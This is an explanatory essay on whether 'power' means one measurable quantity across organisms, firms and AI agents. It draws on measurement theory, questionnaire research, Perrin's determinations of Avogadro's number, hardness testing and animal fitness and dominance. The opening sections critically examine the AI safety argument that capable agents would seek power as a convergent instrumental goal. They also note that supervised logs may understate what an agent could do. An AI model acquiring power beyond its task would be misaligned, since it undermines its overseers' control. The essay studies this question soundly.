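# Whether power means the same thing for organisms, firms and AI agents

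## What would it take for different measures of power to measure one thing?

Power, in its broadest sense, is the ability to bring about effects, either by acting oneself or getting others to act. Many fields measure it, each in its own way. Biologists count descendants and record which animal wins a fight. Economists who study competition compare a firm's prices with its costs or calculate its share of sales. Psychologists use questionnaires, and computer scientists calculate how much an artificial agent could still achieve or influence from its current situation.

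Whether these measures of power are related matters for AI because some writers on AI safety reason from one field to another. They argue that organisms and firms both pursue ends in competition with others, and both gather power. A capable AI agent (a program that chooses its own steps towards a goal) would also pursue ends, so they expect it to gather power too.

These writers often add a more abstract argument about convergent instrumental goals, which are things useful for achieving a wide range of final goals. A final goal is whatever an agent wants for its own sake. Money, for example, helps both someone who wants to sail round the world and someone who wants to found a monastery. If power is similarly useful, then most agents with goals have a reason to acquire it, whatever those goals are. The argument doesn't depend on examples from organisms or firms, but people who find it too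 abstract ask for examples, and these are the ones available.

The cases of organisms and firms are evidence about AI agents only if "power" means the same thing in all three. If organisms gather offspring and firms gather market share, they are gathering different things, and an AI agent that stockpiled computing time would be gathering a third. An AI agent might still do this, but the behavior of lions and supermarkets would not be a reason to expect it.

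### Power to, power over, and power nobody uses

Part of the difficulty predates AI. Philosophers and social scientists distinguish power *to* bring something about from power *over* other people. Either can exist without much of the other. A hermit with a good well and a full barn can do most of what she wants but commands nobody, while the last manufacturer of a typewriter ribbon can dictate terms to its remaining customers but do little else. If every household in a village doubles its store of grain, each can do more, but none gains power over its neighbours. A measure of power *to* can therefore rise for everybody at once, while a measure of power *over* usually can't, because it measures standing relative to others.

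An agent can also have power without using it. An animal that no rival dares to challenge has no fights on record. Any measure that counts fights won or decisions changed will therefore give low scores to agents so obviously strong that nobody tests them. This matters in practice for AI agents, because a log of what an agent did under close supervision does not show what it could have done.

### Same word, same role, same quantity

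Someone who claims that organisms, firms and AI agents all have "power" in one sense could be claiming very little or a great deal.

In the weakest case, the measures share only the word "power". We use "pressure" for both the air in a tyre and the demands on a finance minister, but the gas laws describe only the air. A shared word justifies an analogy, which may suggest where to look, but anything found that way needs its own evidence.

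A stronger claim is that power plays the same role in explanations, though it consists of something different each time. Cigarettes in a prison and banknotes in a shop both serve as money. They share no physical property that matters, yet some generalizations hold for both: people accept them because they expect others to, and people spend the shabby ones first. When things play the same role, we can generalize across them, and observations in one field then count as some evidence about another. The inference from organisms and firms to AI agents requires only that power play the same role in all three.

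The strongest claim is that power is the same quantity everywhere. Mass is such a quantity, so we can compare the masses of a whale, a lorry and a rack of servers in kilograms. Anyone who says that an AI system has become more powerful than a large company, or twice as powerful as last year's system, needs a common quantity or at least a common ranking. People can easily argue that power plays the same role in each case and then talk as if they had shown that it is the same quantity.

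### Constructs and scales

Psychologists have long worked on this kind of problem, because they can directly measure very little of what they study. They call the property a researcher wants to measure a *construct*, and distinguish it from the measure itself. An *operationalization* is a rule that turns the construct into something one can count or calculate. For example, "authority at work" is a construct, and "number of subordinates" is one operationalization of it.

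*Measuring Constructs* (Hoyle, Borsboom and Tay, 2025) widens an older definition of "construct", which covered only attributes of people, to include postulated properties or processes of groups, organizations, situations and environments. This definition covers firms and could easily be extended to animals and programs. But the properties are only postulated, and having a score does not establish that there is a property behind it. Hoyle and colleagues describe a standing disagreement about whether there has to be one. Realists take measurement to approximate an attribute that really exists, while pragmatists judge a measure by the predictions and interventions it allows. A pragmatist could therefore accept one "power" score for wolves and banks if it predicted well enough, but a realist would want to know what in wolves and banks produces the score.

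What we can learn from a number also depends on its scale. Measurement theorists classify scales by how the numbers can be changed without losing information about the world.

- On an *ordinal* scale any change that keeps the order is harmless. Places in a race are ordinal: the runner in second place may have lost by a metre or by a minute.
- On an *interval* scale one may replace x by a + bx, with b positive, so differences carry meaning and ratios don't. Twenty degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as ten; in Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50.
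- On a *ratio* scale one may only multiply by a positive constant. Two rods of one centimetre laid end to end match a rod of two centimetres, and the longer rod is still twice as long in inches.

To know which scale a measure is on, one needs a proof that its numbers mirror relations between the objects themselves, such as the laying of rods end to end. Hoyle and colleagues point out that nobody has such a proof for the great majority of measurements in social psychology, so researchers cannot easily determine which scale they are using. This matters for measures of power in particular, because a number can be on a ratio scale for what it counts but at best on an ordinal scale for the construct it is meant to measure. For example, a manager with forty subordinates has twice as many as a manager with twenty, but it does not follow that the first manager has twice the power.

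### Tests of whether two measures agree

The *jingle fallacy* is assuming that two measures capture the same construct because they share a name, and the *jangle fallacy* is assuming that they capture different constructs because their names differ. The standard check against both goes back to *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959).

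Campbell and Fiske propose measuring several traits, each by several methods, on the same subjects and tabulating every correlation. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square gives the share of variance that two measures have in common.) Different methods of measuring one trait should agree (*convergent validity*), with correlations clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. Three further criteria concern *discriminant validity*, which is whether a measure distinguishes its construct from related ones. Two methods of measuring one trait should agree more closely than measures that share neither trait nor method, and more closely than measures of different traits that share a method. The traits should also relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method is used.

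The demand about shared methods matters because two measures can correlate simply because they use the same method. In one data set that Campbell and Fiske re-examined, people's attitudes to their fathers and to their bosses, both measured by interview, correlated at .64. A researcher could have concluded that people have a general attitude towards authority. But the same people had also filled in a checklist of traits, and attitude to the boss by interview correlated with attitude to the boss by checklist at −.10. In an experiment on animal drives, hunger and thirst correlated at .87 when both were measured with an activity wheel, about as high as each measure's correlation with itself on retesting. Hunger measured with the wheel correlated at .48 with hunger measured with a different apparatus, the obstruction box. Much of what the wheel measured was evidently specific to that apparatus.

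A test can also fail by correlating too strongly with tests of other things. The subtests of a social intelligence test from the 1930s correlated with each other at only .23 to .31, and generally more strongly with subtests of mental alertness. Campbell and Fiske concluded that the data failed to establish social intelligence as a separate dimension. Similarly, if all the measures of power in some field follow size, they will agree with each other but may only be measuring size. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, an article for the 65th anniversary of Campbell and Fiske's framework, keeps the original logic but compares estimated underlying variables instead of raw scores.

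Comparisons between groups also require *measurement invariance*, which means that two individuals with the same true level of a property should have the same expected score whichever group they belong to. A question about how often someone skips meals fails this condition if a high answer reflects poverty in one country and religious fasting in another. Comparing the two countries' average answers would then not show which country is poorer. Psychologists usually check invariance by fitting the same statistical model in each group and testing whether each item has the same baseline and the same strength of relationship to the underlying variable across groups.

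The hardest condition to meet when comparing power across kinds of agent is that the same score must mean the same level of power in each. We can add up the resources held by a squirrel, a firm or an AI agent, but a full store may not mean the same level of power for all three. A squirrel's nuts do little more than get it through the winter, whereas cash can be exchanged for almost anything.

### How the word fares among people

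The easiest case should be power within a single species whose members can answer questions about it. Körner, Overbeck and Schütz (2025) tested that case in *Structuring hierarchy concepts*. From 16,345 potentially relevant reports, they identified 67 validated questionnaires, dating from 1951 to 2023, intended to measure power, status, dominance or prestige, or the desire for one of them.

Körner and colleagues first fixed definitions. They found a consensus in social psychology that power is asymmetric control over valued resources. Influence is the ability to change what others do, believe or feel, and status is the respect a person has in the eyes of others. Dominance and prestige are strategies for gaining rank, the first by frightening people and the second by showing them skill. All of these are forms of power over others, or close to it. Körner and colleagues left out personal power,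 such as autonomy and the belief in one's own effectiveness, partly because research on it has its own jingle-jangle problems (one name for different things, or different names for the same thing) and deserves a separate review.

Then they gave 16 of the questionnaires to 778 people, most of them British and nearly all employed. Thirteen asked about the respondents themselves and three about their supervisors. An exploratory factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying variables that could explain why people answer certain items alike, found three factors behind the self-report items on power: the sense that one can influence others, control over resources at work, and the desire for power. The items on status split similarly.

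| Name on the scales | Two of the factors behind it | Correlation | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Ability to influence, control of resources | .40 | 16% |
| Power | Ability to influence, desire for power | .35 | 12% |
| Power | Control of resources, desire for power | .51 | 26% |
| Status | Respect, social rank | .58 | 34% |
| Status | Respect, desire for status | .38 | 14% |
| Status | Social rank, desire for status | .49 | 24% |

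These correlations are between the inferred factors, not raw questionnaire totals, and they are still low for factors that are all called power. Noise is an unlikely explanation, since nearly all the scales were reliable by the usual standard. A difference in method can't explain it either, because the same people answered the same kind of question about themselves, which if anything should raise the correlations. The two factors that concern *having* power also correlate less with each other than control of resources does with *wanting* power. The single adjective "powerful", used as a self-description, was notably linked only to the desire for power.

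Some scales with different names were hard to tell apart. For example, one widely used dominance scale was hardly distinguishable from a scale of the desire for power. Two well-known questionnaires about supervisors both have items on the power to reward and the power to punish, but the items grouped by questionnaire, so "reward power" in one did not correspond to "reward power" in the other. Körner and colleagues suggest that differences in instructions and response options may partly explain this, as Campbell and Fiske would have suspected.

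These distinctions matter because the different properties often predict different outcomes. Körner and colleagues cite experiments in which holding power made people less fair to others and having status made them fairer. In couples, the experience of power is associated with good outcomes and the need for power with bad ones. A generalization about "power" that drew on both kinds of study would average opposite effects. For the argument about AI, the problem is the difference between having power and wanting it, because "agents seek power" is a claim about what agents pursue, while most measures outside psychology record what they have.

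Still, every correlation in the table is positive, which gives some support to the idea of a single underlying power. Körner and colleagues analysed power, status, prestige and dominance separately because they expected all the items together to yield one global hierarchy factor. Someone who believes in a single power could cite such a factor, much as some psychologists cite a general factor in intelligence tests. Measures limited to formal position also seem to agree more closely. In earlier work, people's level of management, number of subordinates and own estimate of their place in the hierarchy correlated highly.

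Measures of different things can correlate positively because those things cause one another. In Körner and colleagues' model, dominance and prestige lead to control of resources and to respect, and these in turn lead to influence. Rainfall, river levels and insurance claims rise together for the same sort of reason, though they are different quantities. A general factor would show that people who score high on one measure tend to score high on the others, but it would not supply a unit of power.

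Even a questionnaire that works well in one population may not work well in another. The most widely used scale for the sense of power has eight items in English. The German version fits better with six, the Italian version has seven items that divide into two dimensions, and the Spanish version keeps all eight but also has two dimensions. Körner and colleagues recommend further tests of invariance across cultures, and Italian and German speakers differ much less from each other than either group differs from a company.

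Researchers cannot use the correlation test across fields, because Campbell and Fiske's table requires measuring the same subjects by every method, and nothing is an animal, a company and a program at once. They can test whether two biological measures agree on the same animals, or whether two formal measures agree on the same simulated situations, but they cannot correlate fight records with profit margins. To show that the fields share one quantity, somebody would need either a single procedure that works on all three kinds of agent and passes the test of invariance, or separate procedures that lead by calculation to the same number, as the physicist Jean Perrin's very different methods did for the number of molecules in a mole.

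## How did Avogadro's number unite Perrin's methods?

Avogadro's number, N, is the number of molecules in a mole of a substance. A mole is a fixed amount, such as 2 grams of hydrogen gas, 32 grams of oxygen or 18 grams of water. Since 2019 the International System of Units has defined N as exactly 6.02214076 × 10²³. Before that, physicists had to measure it, and the French physicist Jean Perrin won the 1926 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that included several new ways of doing so. He wrote his values as multiples of 10²², so today's value would be 60.2 on his scale.

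The methods seemed to have little in common. Perrin counted specks of resin at different heights in a drop of water, while others measured the glow of furnaces or the brightness of the sky. They got nearly the same value for Avogadro's number, and most physicists concluded that the methods all measured the same quantity.

### Why people doubted the number

In 1811 Amedeo Avogadro proposed that equal volumes of any two gases, at the same temperature and pressure, contain equal numbers of molecules. This let chemists compare the weights of molecules without counting them. A litre of oxygen weighs 16 times as much as a litre of hydrogen, so an oxygen molecule must weigh 16 times as much as a hydrogen molecule. But this method gave only ratios. Perrin (1926), in *Discontinuous Structure of Matter*, pointed out that the laws of chemistry would stay the same if every atom became a billion times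 smaller.

The kinetic theory of gases, which describes a gas as a swarm of moving molecules, offered a way to go beyond ratios. The drag between two layers of gas sliding past each other (the gas's viscosity) depends on how far a molecule travels between collisions, and large molecules collide sooner than small ones. Physicists measured the viscosity, estimated the total volume of the molecules from the volume of the gas when frozen solid, and worked out roughly how many molecules there were. Their answers ranged from 40 to 120. They also had to make simplifying assumptions, such as that molecules are spheres, and better measurements could not remove the resulting error.

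The philosopher van Fraassen (2008) recounts other troubles with the theory in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*. If molecules are smooth, rigid balls, heating a gas at constant pressure should take about 1.67 times as much heat as heating it at constant volume. Experimenters found 1.4, and in 1860 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell thought this overturned the hypothesis. Some decades earlier, the chemist Jean-Baptiste Dumas had tried to find atomic weights from the densities of vapours. His results for mercury and sulphur were inconsistent with the theory, and he said he would like to erase the word "atom" from science. Van Fraassen reads this as a complaint that Dumas couldn't get consistent values for the quantities in the theory, though philosophers often take it as prejudice against invisible things.

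### Counting grains at different heights

Microscopic grains in a liquid jiggle endlessly. Physicists call this Brownian movement, after the botanist Robert Brown, who observed it in 1827. Perrin supposed that such a grain behaves like one enormous molecule. Air thins with altitude because each layer supports only the air above it. If Perrin was right, grains in water should thin with height in the same way, crowded at the bottom and sparse at the top.

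Suppose there are n grains per unit of volume at some level. If the gas laws apply to them, they exert a pressure of nRT/N, where R is the gas constant and T the absolute temperature. The pressure at the bottom of a thin layer must exceed the pressure at the top by the weight of the grains in between. For a layer of thickness dh that weight is n·m′g·dh, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and m′ is the mass of a grain minus the mass of the water it displaces. Now take two levels a height h apart, with n₀ grains per unit of volume at the lower and n at the upper. Adding up the layers between them gives:

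ln(n₀/n) = N·m′g·h / RT

An experimenter can measure or look up everything in this equation except N.

The hard part was getting grains of equal size. Perrin dissolved a resin called gamboge in alcohol and added water, which produced tiny resin spheres of all sizes. He sorted them in a centrifuge every day for several months, and from a kilogram of resin got a few tenths of a gram of grains about 0.75 micrometres across. To measure their size, he let a droplet dry until the grains lined up in rows. To find their density, he looked for a solution of the same density, from which the centrifuge could not separate the grains. Then he photographed thin horizontal slices of the suspension through a microscope and counted the grains.

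In his most careful experiment the number of grains halved with every 6 micrometres of height. We can follow the calculation with round figures, taking a density of 1.20 (the highest Perrin reports for his grains) and a temperature of 20 °C:

- A sphere 0.75 micrometres across has a volume of 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ cubic metres.
- It is 200 kilograms per cubic metre denser than water, so m′ is 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms and m′g is 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ newtons.
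- Halving means that ln(n₀/n) is 0.693, h is 6 × 10⁻⁶ metres, and RT is 2,436 joules per mole.
- N is therefore 0.693 × 2,436 divided by (4.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ × 6 × 10⁻⁶), or about 65 × 10²².

Perrin's exact measurements gave 68. The calculation depends on the cube of the diameter, so reducing the diameter by less than 2 percent would account for the difference.

Perrin and his assistants then varied nearly everything they could. They used grains of two resins, with some grains 50 times as heavy as others, and temperatures from −9 to 60 °C. They also used glycerol, in which grains of the lighter resin collect at the top. The measured value of N stayed the same within the margin of error.

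### Following one grain for a minute

Perrin's other main method used the grains' movement itself. Earlier experimenters had tried to measure how fast the grains move, but their speeds implied kinetic energies about 100,000 times too small. Mayo (1996), in *The Experimental Basis from Which to Test Hypotheses*, explains that they went wrong because a grain changes direction too often for anyone to trace its real path, so the traced path is always too short. The average speed they were measuring had no definite value, because it depends on the interval chosen and grows without limit as the interval shrinks.

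In 1905 Albert Einstein replaced speed with displacement, the straight-line distance between where a grain starts and where it ends up. His formula follows from a balance. In a settled suspension, gravity pulls each grain down at an average speed of m′g/6πaζ, where a is its radius and ζ the viscosity of the liquid. Diffusion carries grains up from the crowded levels at a rate which depends on a diffusion coefficient D and, by the height equation, comes to D·N·m′g/RT. The two must be equal if the suspension is to stay as it is, so the weight cancels and D = RT/(6πaζN). Einstein also showed that D is half the mean square displacement along one axis, ⟨x²⟩, divided by the time t. Hence:

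⟨x²⟩ = RT·t / (3πaζN)

The experimenter marks a grain's position, waits a fixed time, such as a minute, marks it again, and repeats this many times. For a grain 0.75 micrometres across in water at 20 °C, if the root-mean-square displacement along one axis, √⟨x²⟩, is 8 micrometres over a minute, N is about 65 × 10²². If it is 10 micrometres, N is about 41 × 10²².

Coko's *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science* describes three failed attempts to verify Einstein's formula, in Sweden, Germany and France. Victor Henri, who filmed the grains in Paris in 1908, concluded that the formula didn't apply to them. Perrin trusted his height experiments and suspected a mistake in Einstein's reasoning, but colleagues urged him to try the formula, and he did so on grains whose radius he already knew. About 3,000 displacements gave an N of 70.5, the same figure he then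 had from the height experiments.

The close match was partly luck, since both figures were 17 percent above today's value. Perrin's collaborator René Costantin later found that a nearby wall slows a grain, which makes N come out too high, and measurements away from the walls gave 64. The two methods weren't fully independent, because both relied on the radius of the grains. But one formula uses the cube of the radius and the other uses the radius itself, so an error in it would not have shifted both results equally. Perrin's displacement experiments all gave values between 55 and 72, in liquids whose viscosity varied by a factor of 125.

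### Furnaces, radium and the sky

Other physicists calculated N without using grains. Max Planck's formula for the light from a hot cavity contains the gas constant divided by N, because that ratio relates temperature to energy at the scale of single molecules. Planck solved for the ratio, and so for N, from measurements of the light's brightness at different wavelengths, and got 61. H. A. Lorentz, also working from the theory of radiation, got 77.

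Radioactivity made it possible to count atoms almost one by one. Radium shoots out helium atoms, and each one makes a flash on a phosphorescent screen or a jerk in the needle of an electrical instrument. Perrin (1916), in *Atoms*, reports Ernest Rutherford's figure of 34 billion helium atoms per second from a gram of radium, or 1.07 × 10¹⁸ in a year. Chemists who collected the gas got 39 cubic millimetres per gram of radium in a year. A mole of gas fills 22,400 cubic centimetres, about 574,000 times as much, so it must contain about 62 × 10²² atoms.

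The sky is blue because air scatters blue light sideways more than red. If the same mass of air consisted of fewer, larger molecules, it would scatter more light. Lord Rayleigh's theory of scattering therefore connects Avogadro's number with the brightness of the sky compared with that of the sun.

### Thirteen values

Near the end of *Atoms* Perrin put thirteen determinations in a table.

| Kind of phenomenon | What the experimenter used | N (× 10²²) |
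|---|---|---|
| Gases | Viscosity | 62 |
| Brownian movement | Distribution of grains by height | 68.3 |
| Brownian movement | Displacements | 68.8 |
| Brownian movement | Rotations | 65 |
| Brownian movement | Diffusion | 69 |
| Uneven distribution of molecules | Cloudiness of fluids near their critical point | 75 |
| Uneven distribution of molecules | Blue of the sky | 60 (?) |
| Hot cavities | Spectrum of the light | 64 |
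| Charged droplets in a gas | Electric charge | 68 |
| Radioactivity | Charge of the particles | 62.5 |
| Radioactivity | Helium produced | 64 |
| Radioactivity | Radium lost | 71 |
| Radioactivity | Energy given off | 60 |

The question mark is Perrin's own. The highest of the thirteen values is 25 percent above the lowest, a much narrower range than the threefold one physicists had from gases alone. But the average is 66, and eleven of the values are above today's 60.2, so the errors didn't cancel out.

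Thirteen is also too high a count of the separate lines of evidence. The four methods under radioactivity all involve counting particles, and in each of them N is proportional to the count. If the experimenters had missed a tenth of the particles, all four values would have been a tenth too low. The table covers six kinds of phenomenon, which is still a lot given that the experiments could have produced almost any value for N.

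### Why the methods belonged together

Psychologists can correlate questionnaires by giving them to the same people, but Perrin couldn't apply all his methods to the same sample. He counted grains suspended in a liquid for one method, for example, and a furnace has no grains to count. A correlation would also have been weaker evidence than matching values of Avogadro's number, because two thermometers can correlate perfectly while one always reads twice as high as the other.

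The methods belonged together because each had its own theory, and the same N appeared in all of them. Perrin showed this in *Atoms* by eliminating N, which reduces thirteen equations to twelve that relate only observable quantities. For example, one can measure the yellow light from a furnace of molten iron and calculate how fast grains a micrometre across will diffuse in water. Furnace temperature measurements could therefore reveal a mistake in microscope observations of the grains. Before the theory, no one had a reason to think the two were related.

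In a second paper, *Jean Perrin and the Philosophers' Stories*, Coko separates two kinds of evidence that are easy to confuse here. A result is *robust* if it stays the same when the experimenter changes the set-up, as N did when Perrin changed the resin and the temperature. It is *multiply determined* if independent procedures lead to it. A measure can be very robust and still be unrelated to another measure of the same name.

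### What the agreement proved

Philosophers still argue about this. Mayo quotes two well-known arguments from coincidence. Wesley Salmon argues that if there were no molecules, the experiments would be unrelated and their agreement would be an "utterly astonishing coincidence". He concludes that molecules are what the experiments have in common. Nancy Cartwright says that any one of the thirteen experiments would be convincing if we knew exactly how atoms produce what we observe. Usually we don't, so any one result might be an artefact, but it would be strange for thirteen artefacts to agree.

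Mayo accepts that such arguments helped to establish that molecules exist, but she denies that Perrin's work on Brownian movement depended on them. He first had to rule out artefacts in his own experiments, or he would have had no reliable value to compare with anybody else's. Her warning seems to me to apply to measures of power too, because agreement between several measures is much weaker evidence when the measures are poorly understood.

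Van Fraassen argues that scientists from Dalton to Perrin kept adding hypotheses to the atomic theory until it was specific enough for measurements to fix all its quantities. He rejects the usual story that Perrin proved a long-disputed claim about what exists. He starts from two demands that the mathematician Hermann Weyl made of any theory. Measurement must be able to fix the value of each quantity in some circumstances (*determinability*), and different ways of fixing it must give the same value (*concordance*). He adds a third demand from the philosopher Clark Glymour, that the measurements could have refuted the hypothesis. All such measurement relies on theory. A pulley with two weights measures mass only if Newton's laws apply to the pulley, and counting grains measures N only if grains behave like molecules. Van Fraassen also notes that Perrin treated molecules as hard elastic balls,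 a model that physicists already had good reason to think inadequate.

Coko thinks philosophers have paid too much attention to the finished argument and too little to how Perrin arrived at it. As early as 1901, Perrin saw that the kinetic theory gained little support from explaining facts its inventors had designed it to explain, and would gain much more if unrelated phenomena led to the same values. When they did, he used the agreement to defend both Avogadro's number and the doubtful assumptions behind each method. Coko stresses that many of the experimenters worked at the same time without knowing each other's results, so they could not have adjusted their figures to match. He concludes that Perrin did argue from coincidence to the existence of molecules, and that details such as these made the argument strong.

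Chen and Hricko draw a more modest conclusion in *Experimental criteria for accessing reality*. They argue that if experimenters can determine how many of something there are in a given amount of material, they have good reason to believe in it as a collection of separate particles. They think Perrin showed only this. In their view, his results could not confirm the kinetic theory because he used it as a tool. One could object that a constant may have the same value in every method without being a count of anything. Planck's formula, for example, needs only the ratio R/N. The flashes from radium are a better answer to this objection than the agreement between methods, because experimenters counted the flashes.

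None of these philosophers denies that the methods determined one number. Van Fraassen's account is probably the most useful for thinking about power, because it applies before anyone has found a common quantity. It implies that collecting more measures of power can't test a vague theory of it. The theory would first have to be specific enough to connect a quantity with what we observe.

### Hardness, where the tests only share a name

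Engineers and mineralogists also have several tests for a single property, hardness, but these turned out differently. In a scratch test, the mineral that scratches the other counts as harder. In an indentation test, a machine presses a ball or a diamond into the surface, and the operator calculates hardness from the load and the size of the dent. In a rebound test, the operator drops a small hammer onto the surface and records how high it bounces.

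These tests respond to different mixtures of properties. The size of a dent depends mostly on how easily the material deforms permanently, while the height of a bounce depends heavily on how much energy the material returns. A hammer can bounce higher off rubber than off soft steel, even though the steel will easily scratch the rubber.

Engineers convert between hardness tests using standard tables. In the usual table for carbon and low-alloy steels, 40 on the Rockwell C scale corresponds to about 392 on the Vickers scale (both are indentation tests). People made these tables by testing many samples both ways and fitting a curve, and they needed separate tables for other metals, such as brass and aluminium. The conversion works within one class of materials because the relevant properties vary together, which they don't do between classes. The philosopher Mark Wilson discusses hardness in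 *Wandering Significance* (2006) as a word whose use is a patchwork of local practices, with no single property behind all of them.

When a hardness conversion fails for a new alloy, people make another table without concluding that either test is wrong. But if measurements of the sky's light had given an N of 600, physicists would have had to find a mistake or give up part of the theory. Measures of power could easily be like hardness. They could agree well enough among baboons, or among supermarkets, for someone to draw up a conversion table, but that table would be useless for comparing a baboon with a supermarket.

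### Four tests for a common measure of power

A proposed measure would have to pass four tests to show that power is the same quantity in organisms, firms and AI agents, and not just a shared role or word.

1. Its definition must not depend on any one method. N is the number of molecules in a mole whether or not anyone counts grains, but a Vickers hardness is just what the Vickers procedure yields. If "power" means nothing more than share of sales, it can't be something that share of sales and fights won both measure.

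2. A theory must connect it with each thing we observe. A correlation or a fitted table isn't enough. Someone would have to derive from one quantity both how often an animal wins fights and how far a firm can raise its prices.

3. The methods must give results in one unit. Perrin could compare 68 from grains with 64 from hot cavities because both were molecules per mole. Where one method gives bits and another gives dollars, the theory has to supply the exchange rate before anyone can say whether they agree.

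4. The results must have been able to disagree. If researchers choose a new exchange rate for each kind of agent until the answers match, the match is not evidence of anything. This test is harder for power than it was for N, which is the same for every substance, so that Perrin could compare resin with radium. Power differs from one agent to the next. Different methods would have to agree about the same agent, or else the theory would have to contain some constant that comes out the same for animals, companies and programs.

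## What is measured when an organism is called powerful?

Biologists seldom use the word "power". A biologist who called a baboon powerful could mean that the baboon will probably leave many descendants (fitness), that it is hard to beat in a fight (resource-holding potential), that other baboons get out of its way (dominance rank), or that it has something the others want and can't take from it (leverage).

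### Fitness

An organism's fitness is its expected contribution to later generations. The word "expected" is there because of an old objection. If the fittest animals are by definition those that leave the most offspring, then "the fittest leave the most offspring" is true but explains nothing. In the late 1970s the philosophers Susan Mills and John Beatty, and separately Robert Brandon, replied that fitness is a propensity, like fragility. A glass can be fragile and never break. Likewise, if lightning kills one of two identical twin deer before it can breed, the twins were equally fit, even though only one left fawns.

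The expected number of offspring is the sum of each possible number multiplied by its probability. Two types with the same expected number can leave very different numbers of descendants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Fitness* gives an example from Brandon, in which one type has two offspring every year and another has one in odd years and three in even years. Both average two. If parents die after breeding, one founder of the steady type has 1,024 descendants after ten years, and one founder of the variable type has 243. (The entry gives 512 for the steady type, which is the figure after nine years.) The variable type falls behind because numbers multiply from one generation to the next, so a year with one extra offspring doesn't make up for a year with one fewer.

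Brandon therefore subtracted a term for variation:

A*(O,E) = Σ P(Qᵢ)·Qᵢ − f(E,σ²)

A* is the fitness of organism O in environment E, the Qᵢ are the possible numbers of offspring, P(Qᵢ) is the probability of each, and σ² is their variance. The function f is a placeholder that nobody can specify before studying the particular case. In some populations where most individuals leave few offspring, variation in offspring number increases fitness. The Encyclopedia concludes that the formula represents an open-ended set of measures, each suited to its own circumstances.

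In 2013 Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey proposed a single formula instead:

F = exp( lim(t→∞) (1/t) ∫ Pr(ω)·ln φ(ω,t) dω )

Here ω is one possible line of descent from the organism, Pr(ω) is its probability, and φ(ω,t) is the number of descendants in that line after t generations. We take the logarithm of each line's size, average over all possible lines, divide by the number of generations, and undo the logarithm. This gives a long-run growth factor per generation, which is 2 for Brandon's steady type and about 1.73 for the variable one. The formula works only under certain conditions. For example, the population must not fluctuate chaotically. Abrams (2009) also thinks fitness can have one mathematical form, if we first specify which evolutionary effect we are comparing types for. So philosophers disagree about whether fitness is a single quantity, even leaving aside fighting and rank.

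In practice biologists estimate fitness by counting. If parents of type *a* leave seven surviving offspring for every three left by the same number of type *b*, then *a* has a relative fitness of 1 and *b* of 3/7, or 0.43. If the next count is even, either the estimate was wrong or chance affected the result, and earlier counts can't show which, because chance could have affected them too. The Encyclopedia suggests looking at how well each type copes with its surroundings. Sober (2001) makes the related point that fitness both describes an organism's ecology and provides a number for making predictions. With microbes, biologists often mix two strains and compare their growth. If one strain doubles seven times while the other doubles six times, the first has a relative fitness of 7/6, or about 1.17.

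All these figures depend on the environment and on rivals. Owls find a dark mouse harder to see on black lava than on pale sand, so the same coat raises fitness in one place and lowers it in another. A type that doubles every year makes up a shrinking share of the population if its rivals triple. Fitness also cannot rank different species by power, because any species whose numbers hold steady has an average growth factor of 1, whether a bacterium or an elephant. Offspring are hard to count in clones and colonies, which is one reason the biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed measuring control of energy instead.

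### Fighting ability

The biologist Geoff Parker introduced resource-holding potential in 1974, originally calling it resource-holding *power*. *Resource Holding Potential* (Allen and Krofel, 2017) defines it as the physical and physiological traits that affect an animal's ability to win a direct contest over a limited resource. Researchers estimate it from proxies such as body mass, the size of horns or claws, stamina, and the ability to endure damage, and some would add boldness. But if researchers included every trait that predicted victory, the term would just mean whatever makes animals win.

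Groups also have resource-holding potential, which depends mainly on the number of members and how well each of them fights. A single very strong member, such as a mature male, can sometimes offset the other side's advantage in numbers.

The better fighter doesn't always win, because the other animal may want the prize more. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) separated differences in fighting ability from differences in what each contestant stands to gain. A territory owner that has explored the area and built a nest, for example, has more to lose by retreating than an intruder does. Parker (2019), in *So we all choose our own assessment rules*, describes resource-holding potential as absolute fighting ability, which determines how quickly a contest becomes costly for each animal. The value of the resource to each animal is a separate variable.

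A made-up example shows how fighting ability and the value of the food combine. Suppose a large animal loses one unit of fitness per minute of fighting and a small animal loses two. The food is worth four units to the large animal, which has just eaten, and ten to the small one, which is starving. If each is willing to fight until its losses equal the value of the food, the large animal would give up after four minutes and the small one after five. The small animal therefore gets the food, even though it is the worse fighter.

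Male dung flies struggle over females that are laying eggs. *Dung fly struggles* reports that a male guarding a female persisted longer when he had been guarding her for less time, and she therefore had more eggs left to lay. Attackers persisted equally however many eggs were left, apparently because they couldn't estimate the number. A record of who won these struggles would therefore partly reflect how many eggs were at stake.

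Proxies such as body mass also work less well across species. Martin and Ghalambor's *When David Beats Goliath* (2014) compared fights between bird species, such as vultures at carcasses and hummingbirds at flowers. Larger species had the advantage, but it was smaller when the two species were more distantly related. A smaller species may have weapons or skills that its distant relative lacks and that make up for its size. The same body mass can therefore indicate different fighting ability in different species, so measurement invariance fails even within biology.

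### Dominance rank

Dominance rank is an animal's place in the order of who gives way to whom. Researchers watch encounters between pairs and record the winner. They usually count submissive behaviour as well as aggression, so an animal that others are afraid to attack still scores a win whenever one of them moves aside.

In the invented example below, four baboons have each met every other baboon ten times.

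| | Wins over A | Wins over B | Wins over C | Wins over D | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 8 | 9 | 10 | 2.7 | 1 |
| B | 2 | – | 7 | 9 | 1.8 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 3 | – | 6 | 1.0 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 4 | – | 0.5 | 4 |

An animal's score is the sum of the shares of encounters it won against each opponent. A's is 0.8 + 0.9 + 1.0 = 2.7. When every pair has met, this equals the normalized David's score, a standard measure. When some pairs have never met, David's method also gives more credit for beating animals that win often and a larger penalty for losing to animals that lose often. Elo ratings, borrowed from chess, instead change after each encounter. The winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result was unexpected.

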